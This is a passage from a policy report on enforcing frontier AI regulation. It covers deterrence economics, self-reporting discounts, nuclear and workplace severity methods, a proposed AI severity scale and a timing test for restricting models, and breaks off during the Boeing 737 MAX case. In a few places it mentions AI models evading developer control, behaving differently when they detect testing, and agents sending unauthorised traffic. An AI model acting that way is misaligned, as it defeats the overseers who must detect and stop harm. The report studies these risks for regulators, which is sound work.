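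The fine would probably be well below the cap. At a 25% chance of being fined, a $120 million fine has an expected cost of only $30 million, so many more breaches would be profitable. Under SB 53, the same chance gives an expected penalty of at most $250,000 for a single violation. The company could spend that much on a team of engineers while they wait for the test to finish.

The calculation changes if the regulator can also restrict the model. If detection would lead to a restriction that costs the developer another $1 billion, the expected cost of the breach rises to $550 million, more than the $500 million gained by launching a month early. The Commission can't restrict a model just to deter other developers, but a developer that skips a test on a dangerous model has to consider the risk of a restriction, and the 3% cap does not limit what that would cost.

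The people who make the decision may not bear these costs. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, whether authorities target the company or the managers themselves. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date may accept a risk that the shareholders will pay for. This is also a reason to be careful about calling a whole developer "cooperative". Its compliance staff may answer every letter promptly while its product team skips tests.

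Becker's approach is a useful check on the pyramid because it shows when the penalty behind a warning is too small to deter a breach. If a breach is worth $500 million to a developer and the worst realistic outcome is a $120 million fine, the regulator is relying on the developer's conscience or its fear of bad publicity. The regulator may be right to rely on these, but it should recognize that it is doing so.

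### Evidence from factories and workplaces

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, most American factories complied with pollution rules even though regulators rarely inspected them and rarely punished the violations they found. The expected fines were so small compared with the cost of compliance that companies thinking only about fines should have polluted freely. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, the economist who pointed it out in 1988.

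Harrington's explanation was that regulators watched known offenders more closely, so a factory that broke the rules risked a long period of scrutiny as well as a fine. Other economists have suggested that factories reported their own violations in return for leniency, or that managers cared about doing the right thing. Compliance may also have been lower than it seemed. A 2001 study by Norway's environmental regulator found minor violations at about 80% of firms but no serious ones. Norwegian law punished serious violations severely, so this pattern is roughly what Becker would have predicted.

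*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the value of treating repeat offenders more harshly. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels some factories "high priority violators", which then face more inspections and higher fines. One Texas refinery received the label in 2011 after somebody wrongly closed a valve and the plant leaked benzene. When it had another minor release the next year, the regulator doubled the fine because of the label. The refinery lost the label in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control.

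The economists had seven years of data on almost every factory in the most polluting industries, more than 2.3 million quarterly observations in all. They estimated how costly factories found fines, inspections, the label and new equipment, and then simulated how factories would respond to different rules. Without escalation, pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To keep damage at its existing level without escalation, the regulator would have to raise fines by 519%.

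So escalation lets a regulator achieve much more with the same amount of punishment, which matters when a statute caps fines. But in an earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues found that raising fines even more steeply for high priority violators would have little effect on pollution. These results are estimates from a model rather than an experiment, and they compare escalating fines with flat ones. They support the pyramid's escalating penalties but don't test whether regulators should begin with persuasion.

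Scholz has tested that more directly, in workplace safety. He compared areas of the United States where the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforced the rules differently. He reports that a cooperative strategy reduced injuries more efficiently than a less flexible one based on deterrence. OSHA still punished companies in the cooperative areas, but less often and more heavily, which is close to the pyramid's approach. However, the strategies were not assigned at random, so cooperation may have been easier in areas that were already safer.

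He also found that workplaces became safer after OSHA penalised them, but that the size of the penalty made little difference. He attributes this to busy managers overlooking risks until an inspector points them out. If Alpha skipped its test through carelessness, a warning might do as much good as a fine. The finding is less helpful for a developer that skipped the test on purpose. OSHA's penalties were also tiny, so they are weak evidence of how a company would react to a $1 billion fine.

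Researchers still know surprisingly little about how to deter corporate crime (Yeager, 2016, *The Elusive Deterrence of Corporate Crime*). They know even less about deterring frontier AI developers, because there are few of them and hardly any completed cases. Simulations might eventually help. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which a regulator responds to incidents with increasingly severe measures, but it examines whether evaluators should keep the contents of their benchmarks secret. It does not compare how well developers behave under different styles of enforcement.

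Some of the older evidence may also not apply to AI. Factory managers usually accept that benzene is bad for people, but AI researchers disagree about which tests are worth running. A developer that thinks a test is pointless may see the penalty for skipping it as unfair. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) hypothesizes that this kind of enforcement works only if the regulator can align the law and people's moral views. If that is right, the AI Office should explain why it wants a test before it punishes anyone for not running it.

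### A discount for owning up

Becker's approach allows one kind of leniency. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that reducing the penalty for companies that report themselves does not weaken deterrence if the regulator sets the size of the reduction correctly.

In the earlier example, the developer with a turnover of $40 billion faces a 25% chance of a $1.2 billion fine if it stays silent about a breach, or $300 million on average. If the regulator charges slightly less than $300 million for a breach that the developer reports itself, the developer will report it. Before the breach, the developer expects to pay about the same amount under either policy, so it has about as much reason to comply. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and, more importantly for AI, learns about the danger while there may still be time to act.

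The discount in this example is 75%, the chance that the developer would otherwise have escaped detection. It should shrink as discovery becomes more likely. If a former employee has already contacted a journalist and the chance of discovery is 90%, the discount should be only 10%. A developer that confesses after receiving a request for information tells the regulator little that it would not soon have learned, and should get little or no discount. If the regulator forgives every reported breach completely, a developer can skip the test, collect the profits from an early launch and then confess.

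A regulator will never know the chance of discovery this precisely, but it could publish a rough scale of discounts. It might offer a large discount for a report within days of finding the problem, a smaller one for a later report, and none once an investigation has started. The Commission learned of some of the 2026 incidents from the press, which suggests that the existing incentives to report are too weak. A discount may not be enough, since American companies have rarely reported their own crimes even where the law rewards them for doing so. They may fear lawsuits from customers more than the fine.

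Since 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let inspectors forgo a penalty altogether when an airline or a pilot breaks a rule because of a simple mistake, a flawed procedure, poor understanding or rusty skills. Under what the FAA now calls its Compliance Program, inspectors can deal with these violations through training, advice or a change of procedure. The idea is that people who fear punishment hide their mistakes, and that other crews then repeat them.

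Under the program, the FAA still turns to enforcement if a violation was intentional or reckless, or created an unacceptable risk to safety. It may also do so if the company will not fix the problem or keeps repeating it. In the case of the skipped test, an inspector could treat the failure as poor understanding if the engineers had sincerely misread the framework. If they knew that the test was due and released the model anyway, they would not qualify for the program, even if the company reported them the next day.

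Critics of the program doubt that the FAA checks repairs carefully enough. In 2021, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General examined how the agency handled maintenance violations at American Airlines. In the great majority of sampled cases, FAA staff had accepted an explanation from the airline that did not identify the real cause. This kind of leniency does little for the public, because the airline avoids a penalty and the fault can come back.

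A worse danger is that a regulator may let a company that discloses a safety problem carry on before fixing it, as happened under an older FAA voluntary disclosure scheme. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. The disclosure was a good reason to reduce the fine, but it did not make the aircraft safe. Alpha's prompt confession likewise shows that Alpha is honest, but not that its model is harmless.

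### When the first breach could be a catastrophe

Tit-for-tat lets the company cheat once before the regulator responds. In Scholz's example this means an extra 50 tons of sulphur for one year, which the agency can accept because the many years of cooperation that follow make up for it. The argument fails if the first breach could kill thousands of people, because even the harshest response in the next round would come too late for the victims.

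A large fine does little to solve this problem either. It deters a company only if the company expects to be worse off, and a developer may sincerely believe that an unsafe model is safe. Scholz himself notes that companies tend to see the profits from an innovation long before anyone understands its dangers. One response is to require approval before a product reaches the market, as the United States does for prescription drugs, so that the regulator does not have to wait for a breach.

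Defenders of the pyramid allow regulators to skip steps in some cases. Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* calls starting near the base a "presumption", which a regulator can depart from for a good reason. Ayres and Braithwaite also accept that persuasion fails against a ruthless company that the regulator will meet only once. For companies that threats don't move, and for breaches too profitable to deter, they want measures that make it impossible for the company to continue, such as withdrawing its licence.

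Letting a regulator start at the top of the pyramid answers the objection, but the regulator can then no longer use the pyramid to decide where to start. It has to judge how severe the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and a developer's cooperation is not evidence about either. For example, a cooperative developer's model might already be able to help someone attack a power grid.

The developer's conduct can still affect how much compulsion the regulator needs. If Alpha takes its model offline on the evening it discovers the skipped test and lets the regulator confirm this, an order to do so would add little. If Alpha apologises but keeps the model running, and the missing test concerns a serious danger, the regulator should still restrict the model, but it can be lenient about the fine. Beta should face the same restriction, a full penalty for hiding the breach, and closer inspection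 of its next few releases until it has earned back some trust.

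## How should severity be judged?

Two safety regulators have published detailed methods for judging severity. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), compares the danger an inspector finds with the danger the law allows. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates how much a failure raised the chance of a reactor accident. An AI regulator could copy much of HSE's method, but it couldn't yet make the probability estimates that the NRC relies on.

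### The gap between actual and accepted risk

HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* is a guide for inspectors deciding how to respond to a breach. If there is a risk of serious injury, the inspector first deals with that risk by stopping the work or seizing the dangerous object. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Enforcement decision-making model* (2026) has a similar shortcut called the "red pathway".

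The inspector then estimates the actual risk, which combines the harm that could credibly occur with its likelihood. Harm is serious if it could kill or permanently disable someone, significant if it could keep someone off normal work for more than three days, and otherwise minor. The inspector rates the likelihood as probable, possible, remote or negligible. Inspectors mostly rely on judgement for both, and they use a separate grid for major accidents that could injure many people.

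The inspector then determines the benchmark risk, which is the risk that would remain if the company did everything the law requires. The difference between the actual risk and the benchmark is the "risk gap", which can be nominal, moderate, substantial or extreme. The benchmark can be above zero. For example, if barriers can't be fitted along the edge of a new floor on a building site, workers may still fall, but nets would turn a possible death into a possible minor injury. The inspector holds the company responsible only for the extra risk created by the missing nets.

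The response also depends on how clear the standard was. A "defined" standard is a minimum set out in law or an approved code. An "established" standard is a published or well-known one, such as an industry code. An "interpretative" standard is one that inspectors or specialists work out from a general duty. A company that ignores a clear rule can expect a stronger response than one that had to guess what was required. The table shows the response HSE expects an inspector to start from.

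| Risk gap | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretative standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice; consider prosecution | Improvement notice |
| Substantial | Improvement notice | Improvement notice | Letter |
| Moderate | Improvement notice | Letter | Letter |
| Nominal | Verbal warning | Verbal warning | Verbal warning |

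An improvement notice is a binding order to correct a breach by a set date.

One of HSE's examples is a lathe with an unguarded, spinning metal bar. Somebody will probably touch the bar and could die, so the actual risk is a probable serious injury. British regulations require companies to prevent access to such bars. If the company complied, nobody could touch the bar, so the benchmark is no likelihood of serious injury. The gap between the actual risk and the benchmark is therefore extreme. The inspector can stop the lathe immediately with a prohibition notice. Because the standard is defined, the table then lists an improvement notice and possible prosecution as the response.

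The inspector then considers the company's record and general standards, any actual harm, and whether the company broke the law to save money. These factors usually move the response by no more than one step. If the company had removed the guard to work faster, the inspector might add a prosecution to the improvement notice. For a less dangerous breach, a good record could reduce an improvement notice to a letter.

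The last check is whether the response serves the public interest. The inspector considers whether it would protect vulnerable people, secure lasting compliance and deter other companies, and whether it would do more harm than good, for example by closing a workplace over a nominal gap. Inspectors can depart from the model's result if they record their reasons. HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* calls the model a guide rather than a strict set of rules.

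Under this method, the inspector would decide how dangerous it was to skip the test before taking into account a confession from a developer like Alpha. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees Britain's nuclear sites, is less forgiving. Under its *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, a company's record can make the response harsher but not milder, although the public interest can still justify a milder one.

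### Putting a number on a failure

The NRC's traditional method sorts violations into four severity levels. Levels I and II involve actual or high potential consequences for public health and safety, according to the NRC. Level III violations cause significant concern, and Level IV violations are less serious but more than minor. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains that the top three levels lead to an "escalated" process that can end in a fine, while the NRC usually handles Level IV violations without a formal citation.

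For operating power reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) puts most failures through its Significance Determination Process. Analysts estimate how much the failure raised the reactor's core-damage frequency, the yearly chance that its fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged, and assign the failure a colour based on the size of the increase. The NRC's Action Matrix then links these colours to five levels of response, from normal inspections to a ban on operating.

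The table shows the NRC's long-standing thresholds and where a single finding placed a plant in the matrix before the NRC revised it in 2026. The thresholds are ten times stricter for the chance of a large, early release of radioactivity.

| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Column | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | Normal inspections; the company fixes the fault |
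| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 2 | Extra inspection of the cause and the repair |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3 | Broader inspection, including related weaknesses |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | 4 | Inspection across the plant; possible binding orders |

Suppose a reactor's estimated chance of core damage is 2 in 100,000 a year when all its equipment works. A backup generator powers the cooling pumps if the grid fails, and without it the chance would be 14 in 100,000. Inspectors find that poor maintenance left the generator unable to start for the past 30 days. A full year without the generator would add 12 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. Thirty days is about 8% of a year, so the failure added slightly less than 1 in 100,000. The failure is rated White, and the plant moves to Column 2.

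If the fault had lasted 31 days, the finding would have been Yellow and the plant would have gone to Column 3. No estimate of this kind is accurate to within a day, so a company near a threshold has good reason to dispute it. Staff can also disagree earlier, when they decide whether a fault is important enough to rate. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) notes that a review board must now meet when staff disagree at this stage.

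The verbal descriptions of the colours have been less stable than the numbers. In February, the NRC (2026) removed these descriptions from its Enforcement Policy, and NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) records new definitions of White and Yellow in July. An AI regulator that rated failures only as "serious" or "substantial" would probably also have trouble keeping its definitions stable.

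Under the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a White finding that the company identified itself no longer moves the plant to another column, although inspectors still follow it up. The change is meant to encourage companies to look for such faults, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The finding is still White because the fault is equally serious whoever finds it. An AI regulator should likewise reward companies for finding their own faults by responding more lightly, rather than by lowering the severity rating.

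### Luck, patterns and lies

The NRC rates the generator's failure even though the grid stayed up during those 30 days and nothing went wrong. HSE likewise tells inspectors to base the risk gap on the potential for harm, not on what happened. Otherwise, two companies with the same unguarded lathe would get different ratings if only one company's operator had been hurt.

Actual harm still matters, because it proves that the safeguards failed and leaves victims with a claim to justice. HSE considers the harm later, as one of the facts about the company, and normally expects a prosecution when a breach of the law causes a death.

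The skipped AI test is a harder case than the lathe because nobody knows whether the model was dangerous. Suppose the company runs the test late and the model turns out to be harmless. The regulator should then lower its estimate of the present risk. But when it considers a fine, it should look at what the company knew on the day of release, when it released the model without knowing whether it would endanger other people's networks.

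A systemic weakness is also more severe than a single lapse, as ONR's guidance on reporting incidents at nuclear sites illustrates. Failing to report one event is a minor shortcoming that usually leads to advice. If a site repeatedly misjudges how serious its incidents are, its arrangements are "inadequate", and ONR sends an enforcement letter. A site with no reporting process can expect a binding notice.

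HSE and the NRC disagree about whether small failures add up. When an HSE inspector considers prosecution, the cumulative effect of several faults determines the overall risk gap. The NRC decided in 2026 that several White findings should no longer push a plant from Column 2 into Column 3, a change that Morgan Lewis says better reflects the findings' importance for safety. The NRC's approach makes sense if the findings are unrelated. But if a developer skips three minor tests because managers always want to launch before the end of the quarter, the next test it skips could be a major one. So an AI regulator should ask whether failures have a common cause before it adds them together.

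Any method that judges severity by risk has difficulty with lies to the regulator. If a nuclear company falsifies a report, the reactor's chance of core damage stays the same, so the violation would be rated Green. For this reason, the NRC still uses its severity levels for some violations at reactors. In a vote on the policy, an NRC commissioner supported keeping them for violations that are wilful or that affect the agency's ability to oversee a plant.

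The British regulators also have a separate scale for duties that don't directly control risk. HSE's *Enforcement decision* says a company can break such a duty without creating actual risk. HSE does not usually prosecute these breaches, but it normally does if a company deliberately gives false information about a significant risk. ONR puts deliberately withholding a security report in the same category as having no reporting at all.

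An AI regulator depends on honest reports even more than a nuclear regulator does, because it has no inspectors stationed on site. Lying about one test doesn't make a developer's model more dangerous, but the regulator then has to doubt every other result the developer has supplied.

### Why AI has no core-damage frequency

Core damage in a nuclear reactor is one physical event, and engineers largely agree on how it could happen. They can list the pumps, valves and generators that would have to fail, and combine failure rates from decades of operation to estimate how likely core damage is. A frontier AI model could help somebody make a pathogen, break into a hospital's network or escape its developer's control, and each of these would need its own estimate. The model also has no parts with known failure rates, and a new version may replace it before anyone has collected much data.

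Many AI dangers also depend on people. Unlike a mechanical part, an attacker who meets a new safeguard looks for a way round it, so last year's attack rate may be a poor guide to this year's.

Even estimates of reactor risk deserve caution. By 2011, at least five power reactors had melted down in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 3,000 reactor-years. Typical estimates for modern plants were below one per 10,000 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, since one tsunami caused three of the meltdowns and Chernobyl had an unusual design, but it suggests that detailed calculations can miss important causes of meltdowns.

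Evaluations can supply some of the evidence needed to judge severity. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice network 100 times and it fails every time. They can be 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below about 3%. But at a 3% success rate, 10,000 attempts would still produce about 300 successes. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million failures in a row. Real attackers may also be more skilled than the testers, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

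Incident reports show how safeguards perform outside the laboratory, but only if developers file them. If California's allegations about OpenAI's undisclosed incidents are right, an estimate based on public disclosures would be too low by a factor of three. A regulator also needs to know how many times the agents ran, because 80 incidents in a thousand runs would be alarming, while 80 in a billion might suggest that containment usually works.

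Independent assessors can examine safeguards directly. They can check whether a monitoring system is switched on, give a skilled team two weeks to get past it, and report how far the team got. The regulator then learns whether any working safeguard protects people from a model's dangerous abilities, though not the yearly probability of a disaster.

ONR bases its ratings on this sort of evidence. Its inspectors combine the possible consequences with the state of the safeguards, which they rate as acceptable, weakened, or absent or inadequate. If the consequences could be serious, weakened safeguards create a substantial risk, and absent or inadequate ones create an extreme risk. For security, ONR follows a government requirement to treat a physical or cyber attack as certain, so inspectors can concentrate on whether the defences would hold without having to guess how often terrorists will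 attack a power station. An AI regulator could likewise treat attempts to steal model weights as certain.

Any overall probability of catastrophe would be very uncertain. Suppose analysts calculate it by multiplying estimates of how often somebody will attempt a catastrophic attack, how likely a model is to make it succeed, and how likely the safeguards are to miss it. Each estimate could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the product could still be about 50 times too high or too low. If the best estimate is 1 in 100,000 a year, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 in 5 million to 1 in 2,000, a range that runs from Green to Red on the NRC's scale.

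Inspectors should judge severity even when the data is poor. In its guidance on health risks, where exposure is often hard to measure, HSE expects inspectors to make a best estimate from the evidence they have. It adds that enforcing the duty to assess the risk might itself be a high priority. In its *Enforcement guidance framework*, HSE tells those who write guidance on poorly measured risks to explain the basis of their estimates. An AI regulator should publish its reasons with each rating and treat a skipped evaluation as more than a paperwork fault, because nobody can judge the danger without the result.

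### Fifty casualties, a billion dollars or "gravity"

Legislators have mostly described the harm rather than specifying probabilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have helped with a weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

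The definition is reasonably clear, but it leaves a lot out. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, because no single incident reaches $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The bill also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form without an AI model. These limits are sensible for a law about catastrophes, but they make a poor scale for individual failures. An attack that seriously injured 45 people would not qualify, and there would be no distinction between one that seriously injured 51 and one that killed 50,000.

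The EU's AI Act is vaguer and covers more. It attaches no number to the "gravity" that the Commission must weigh when it sets a fine. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act treats threats to privacy and equal treatment as risks without giving numerical thresholds for them. He mainly discusses AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, but a fine for a frontier developer raises the same difficulty. The Commission could call a huge leak of private conversations grave even if nobody was injured, and it could also call a lie to the AI Office grave. This flexibility means that developers can't predict how the Commission will compare the two.

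The bill's threshold mainly determines which dangers a developer must manage, while gravity helps determine how much it pays after breaking a rule. An AI regulator could use a threshold like the bill's to identify the worst cases and a broader judgement for everything below it.

The bill's test of acceptable risk is less suitable for judging severity, because it allows a model's benefits to offset the danger. Suppose a model is worth $20 billion a year to the public but has a 1% chance each year of causing an attack that kills 100,000 people. If a verifier values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, half the benefits, so the model could pass. By contrast, an increase of one percentage point in a reactor's yearly chance of core damage would be 100 times the NRC's threshold for Red, even though core damage may not kill anyone. A cautious verifier could give extra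 weight to large disasters, but the bill's definition does not require it.

The NRC gives a failed generator the same colour whether or not the reactor supplies a large city. HSE inspectors consider the negative effects of enforcement on workers and others only near the end, after they have rated the danger. AI regulators should use the same order. A hospital's reliance on a model doesn't make the model less dangerous, but it may be a reason to restrict the model gradually or exempt the hospital from the restriction.

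### A severity scale for AI failures

The scale below was created for this report, and no regulator uses it. It adapts ONR's combination of consequences and safeguards, and its highest category of harm comes from the bill. The regulator first identifies the worst harm that the failure could credibly contribute to. "Credibly" means that there is some evidence for it, such as a test result, a similar incident or an expert assessment of the model's abilities. The regulator then rates the safeguards that were still working after the failure.

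| Worst credible harm | Safeguards tested and working | Safeguards weakened | Safeguards absent or untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | Moderate | High | Extreme |
| Serious: any death or serious injury, or a major break-in or leak | Low | Moderate | High |
| Limited: disruption or loss that victims can recover from | Low | Low | Moderate |

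ONR treats the risk as nominal whenever the safeguards are acceptable. The scale for AI is stricter in the top row because tests of AI safeguards are less reliable than tests of a reactor's pumps. The regulator should raise the rating by one level if the cause of the failure is likely to affect other models or releases. It should also record how confident it is in the rating, so that readers can tell a "high" based on one disputed test from one based on a confirmed break-in. The rating doesn't cover how soon the harm could happen, which the regulator should judge separately.

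The four kinds of failure need slightly different treatment, as the next table shows.

| Failure | What the regulator rates | A milder case | A more severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing paperwork | The danger that the document would have revealed, and whether the developer hid it | A late summary of a test that the model passed: low | A concealed report of a major break-in: high |
| Departure from the safety framework | The danger that the promised step was meant to control, and what else controlled it | The developer ran an equivalent test under another name: low | The developer released a model with known bioweapon abilities and none of the promised safeguards: extreme |
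| Inadequate safeguard | How well the safeguard resists a competent attack | Users can bypass a filter to get mildly harmful answers: low | Outsiders can easily steal the weights of a highly dangerous model: extreme |
| Incident | The actual harm or the credible potential harm, whichever is worse | An agent briefly reaches an outside website and changes nothing: low | An agent damages a hospital's network and patients could have died: high |

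The concealed report in the first row rates "high" even if the developer has since repaired the fault that allowed the break-in, because the regulator could not check the repair or warn other developers.

In the constructed case, the previous model had passed the network test that the company skipped. That is some evidence against a catastrophe, but a major break-in is still credible. If nobody has tested the company's other safeguards against this kind of attack, the rating is "high". If an outside assessor had recently confirmed that the company's monitoring detects and blocks such attacks, the rating would fall to "low". If the previous model had barely passed, a catastrophe would be more credible, and with untested safeguards the rating would be "extreme".

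The company could change the rating within days by running the test. Counting an untested safeguard as absent therefore gives developers a strong reason to produce the missing evidence, and it stops them from keeping their ratings down by not looking for problems.

### The problem of tiny chances

A common objection to scales like this is that small chances of enormous disasters will dominate them. If severity is harm multiplied by probability, almost any failure at an AI company can look severe. Suppose a developer publishes a risk summary one day late, and a critic claims the delay has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping to cause human extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the expected loss is eight lives, so the late summary would count as worse than a factory accident that is certain to kill one person.

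Regulators should rate a failure only by how much it added to the danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures the increase in core-damage frequency, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive measures the "risk gap" between the actual risk and the risk that would remain if the company had complied. Submitting the summary of a completed test a day late leaves the model and its safeguards unchanged, so it adds practically no danger, however dangerous frontier AI may be in general. A critic who considers the delay severe would have to explain how it makes a disaster more likely.

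The requirement for evidence excludes many of the remaining cases, because a probability like one in a billion is usually made up. The scale also puts all catastrophes in one category, so predicting more deaths doesn't give a catastrophe a higher rating. ONR similarly gives no additional weight to multiple deaths when it rates consequences.

These limits have drawbacks. A disaster that kills a million people is far worse than one that kills 60, and a regulator with too few staff should deal with the larger danger first. It can still do that when it chooses which case to open first, even if both have the same rating. The demand for evidence is a more serious drawback, because the first model able to do something terrible may arrive before anyone has evidence that such a model is possible. Treating missing tests as missing safeguards helps only if somebody has thought of the right test.

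The objection is also partly right about the most capable models. When evaluators find that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, most failures of the safeguards against that use belong in the top row of the scale, and none can rate below "moderate". The regulator then has to distinguish between these failures by the state of the safeguards, so it needs people who can test the safeguards rather than better guesses about the probability of an attack.

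## When is harm too close for a warning?

A warning or remediation plan is enough only if the developer can finish the repair before serious harm occurs, because the danger remains while the developer works. Regulators cannot infer how much time they have from a severity rating. There may be months to repair an "extreme" failure if the danger begins only with the developer's next launch, but only a few hours to repair a "high" one if attackers are already using the model.

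### The timing test

A warning or a remediation plan is adequate if:

time to harm > time to notify + time to repair + time to verify + a margin

The margin allows for delays and for mistakes in the other estimates. If the left side is smaller, the regulator should restrict the dangerous activity until somebody has verified the repair.

For the skipped network test, suppose the regulator needs two days to notify the company and get a reply, the company needs ten days to run the test, and an outside evaluator needs five days to confirm the result. That makes 17 days, or about 26 with a 50% margin. The regulator can accept a plan if security experts think attackers would need three months to turn the model into a useful weapon, but not if attackers did it within a week with a similar model. The work may also take longer than 26 days, because the company will still have to build a safeguard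 if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Time to harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. If experts' estimates range from one week to one year, a month-long repair would finish before the average estimate but too late if harm came within a week. The regulator should therefore use the shortest estimate backed by credible evidence.

A regulator should count the time allowed for a repair from the start of the failure, not from the day it found out. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July. A regulator that allowed 60 days for a repair from the date of the audit would have allowed about 120 days from when the engineers saw the traffic.

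The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it "while intervention can still alter the outcome". It proposes that developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A regulator could use the checking time as its estimate of the time to verify. The paper also proposes that each developer name the person who can stop a model and show that somebody has used or tested the stop. This matters for timing because an order to take a model offline within an hour is of little use if the developer needs two days to work out how.

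Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a check's length doesn't determine its quality, and that nobody has shown their proposals would work. Still, a developer that has never measured how long its checks take can't credibly promise to finish one in five days.

### What a month of waiting costs

The timing test works best when harm takes time to develop. Many dangers have no such delay, because there is a small chance of an attack on any given day. The regulator then has to compare the expected harm from waiting with the burden of a restriction.

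Suppose a flaw in a model's safeguards creates a 0.1% chance each day of an attack that does $10 billion of harm, and the repair will take 30 days. The chance of an attack before the repair is finished is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 2.96%, so the expected loss is about $296 million. Taking the model offline until then would cost the developer and its customers $5 million a day, or $150 million in total. That is less than the expected loss, so the regulator should take the model offline.

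Suppose the regulator is only 40% sure that its diagnosis is right, and that the model is harmless if the diagnosis is wrong. The expected loss falls to 40% of $296 million, or about $118 million. That is less than the restriction would cost, so the regulator should leave the model online and require a remediation plan. The expected loss would equal the cost of the restriction if the regulator were about 51% sure.

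Whether the repair takes two weeks or two months makes almost no difference to this comparison, because each day offline costs $5 million and each day online adds about $10 million of expected harm if the diagnosis is right. Better evidence makes a much bigger difference. Suppose a three-day test would settle whether the flaw is real. If the regulator leaves the model online during the test, and restricts it for the other 27 days only if the flaw is confirmed, the expected cost is about $66 million. Taking the model offline during the test as well raises that to about $69 million. Both are far cheaper than deciding on day one what to do for the whole month.

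A regulator can also restrict part of what a model does. Suppose the developer can block the model from connecting to outside networks, which costs $1 million a day and removes 80% of the danger. The table gives the expected cost of each choice over 30 days, including the cost of any restriction and any remaining expected harm.

| Choice | If the diagnosis is certain | If the regulator is 40% sure |
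|---|---|---|
| Leave the model online | $296 million | $118 million |
| Take the model offline | $150 million | $150 million |
| Block outside connections | $90 million | $54 million |

The partial restriction is best in both columns, so the regulator can impose it without first deciding how sure it is. But this assumes the restriction removes 80% of the danger. If users can get round the block and it removes only 20%, the developer pays $30 million for little protection, and at 40% confidence the total is slightly higher than for leaving the model alone.

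A regulator can also reasonably act on weaker evidence when the harm could be much worse. If the possible loss is $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the break-even level of confidence falls from about 51% to about 5%. The regulator still needs some evidence, as it does when it rates severity.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation adds up everyone's costs as if one person paid them all. But the developer and its customers pay for a restriction, while an attack would mostly hurt people who never chose to use the model. A developer making the same calculation for itself will count the full $150 million but only the part of the $296 million that a court might make it pay. It may therefore honestly advise the regulator to wait.

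A restriction can also create danger. Some customers use an AI model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and they lose that help when the model goes offline. Others will switch to a competitor's model, which may have worse safeguards. A regulator should ask about both before assuming that taking a model offline causes no harm.

The most important fact that an ordinary comparison of expected costs leaves out is that some harm is irreversible. If the regulator wrongly takes a model offline for 30 days, the developer can resume business afterwards, and the government could even compensate it, but nobody can undo deaths caused by a model the regulator wrongly left online. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when people expect to learn more soon, it is worth giving up some expected benefit to avoid a step they can't take back.

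There is no accepted formula for how much extra weight to give irreversible harm, but a small amount can decide a case like this. If the regulator counts the harm at one and a half times its dollar value, the $118 million becomes $177 million, and taking the model offline is again cheaper than leaving it alone. The regulator should then state the weight it used so that others can dispute it.

Restrictions can also do permanent damage. A small developer that loses a month's income may lose its investors and close, and a delay to medical research can cause deaths that nobody counts. Regulators should give the extra weight to losses that no one can repair or compensate, whether those losses would come from restricting a system or from leaving it unrestricted.

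### The two groundings of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators faced this choice after a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Nine days after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to update the flight manual with instructions on how pilots should respond. Airlines kept flying the 737 MAX while Boeing rewrote the software.

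In December, FAA staff estimated that leaving the design unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every two or three years once several thousand of the aircraft were in service. A congressional committee revealed the estimate a year later.

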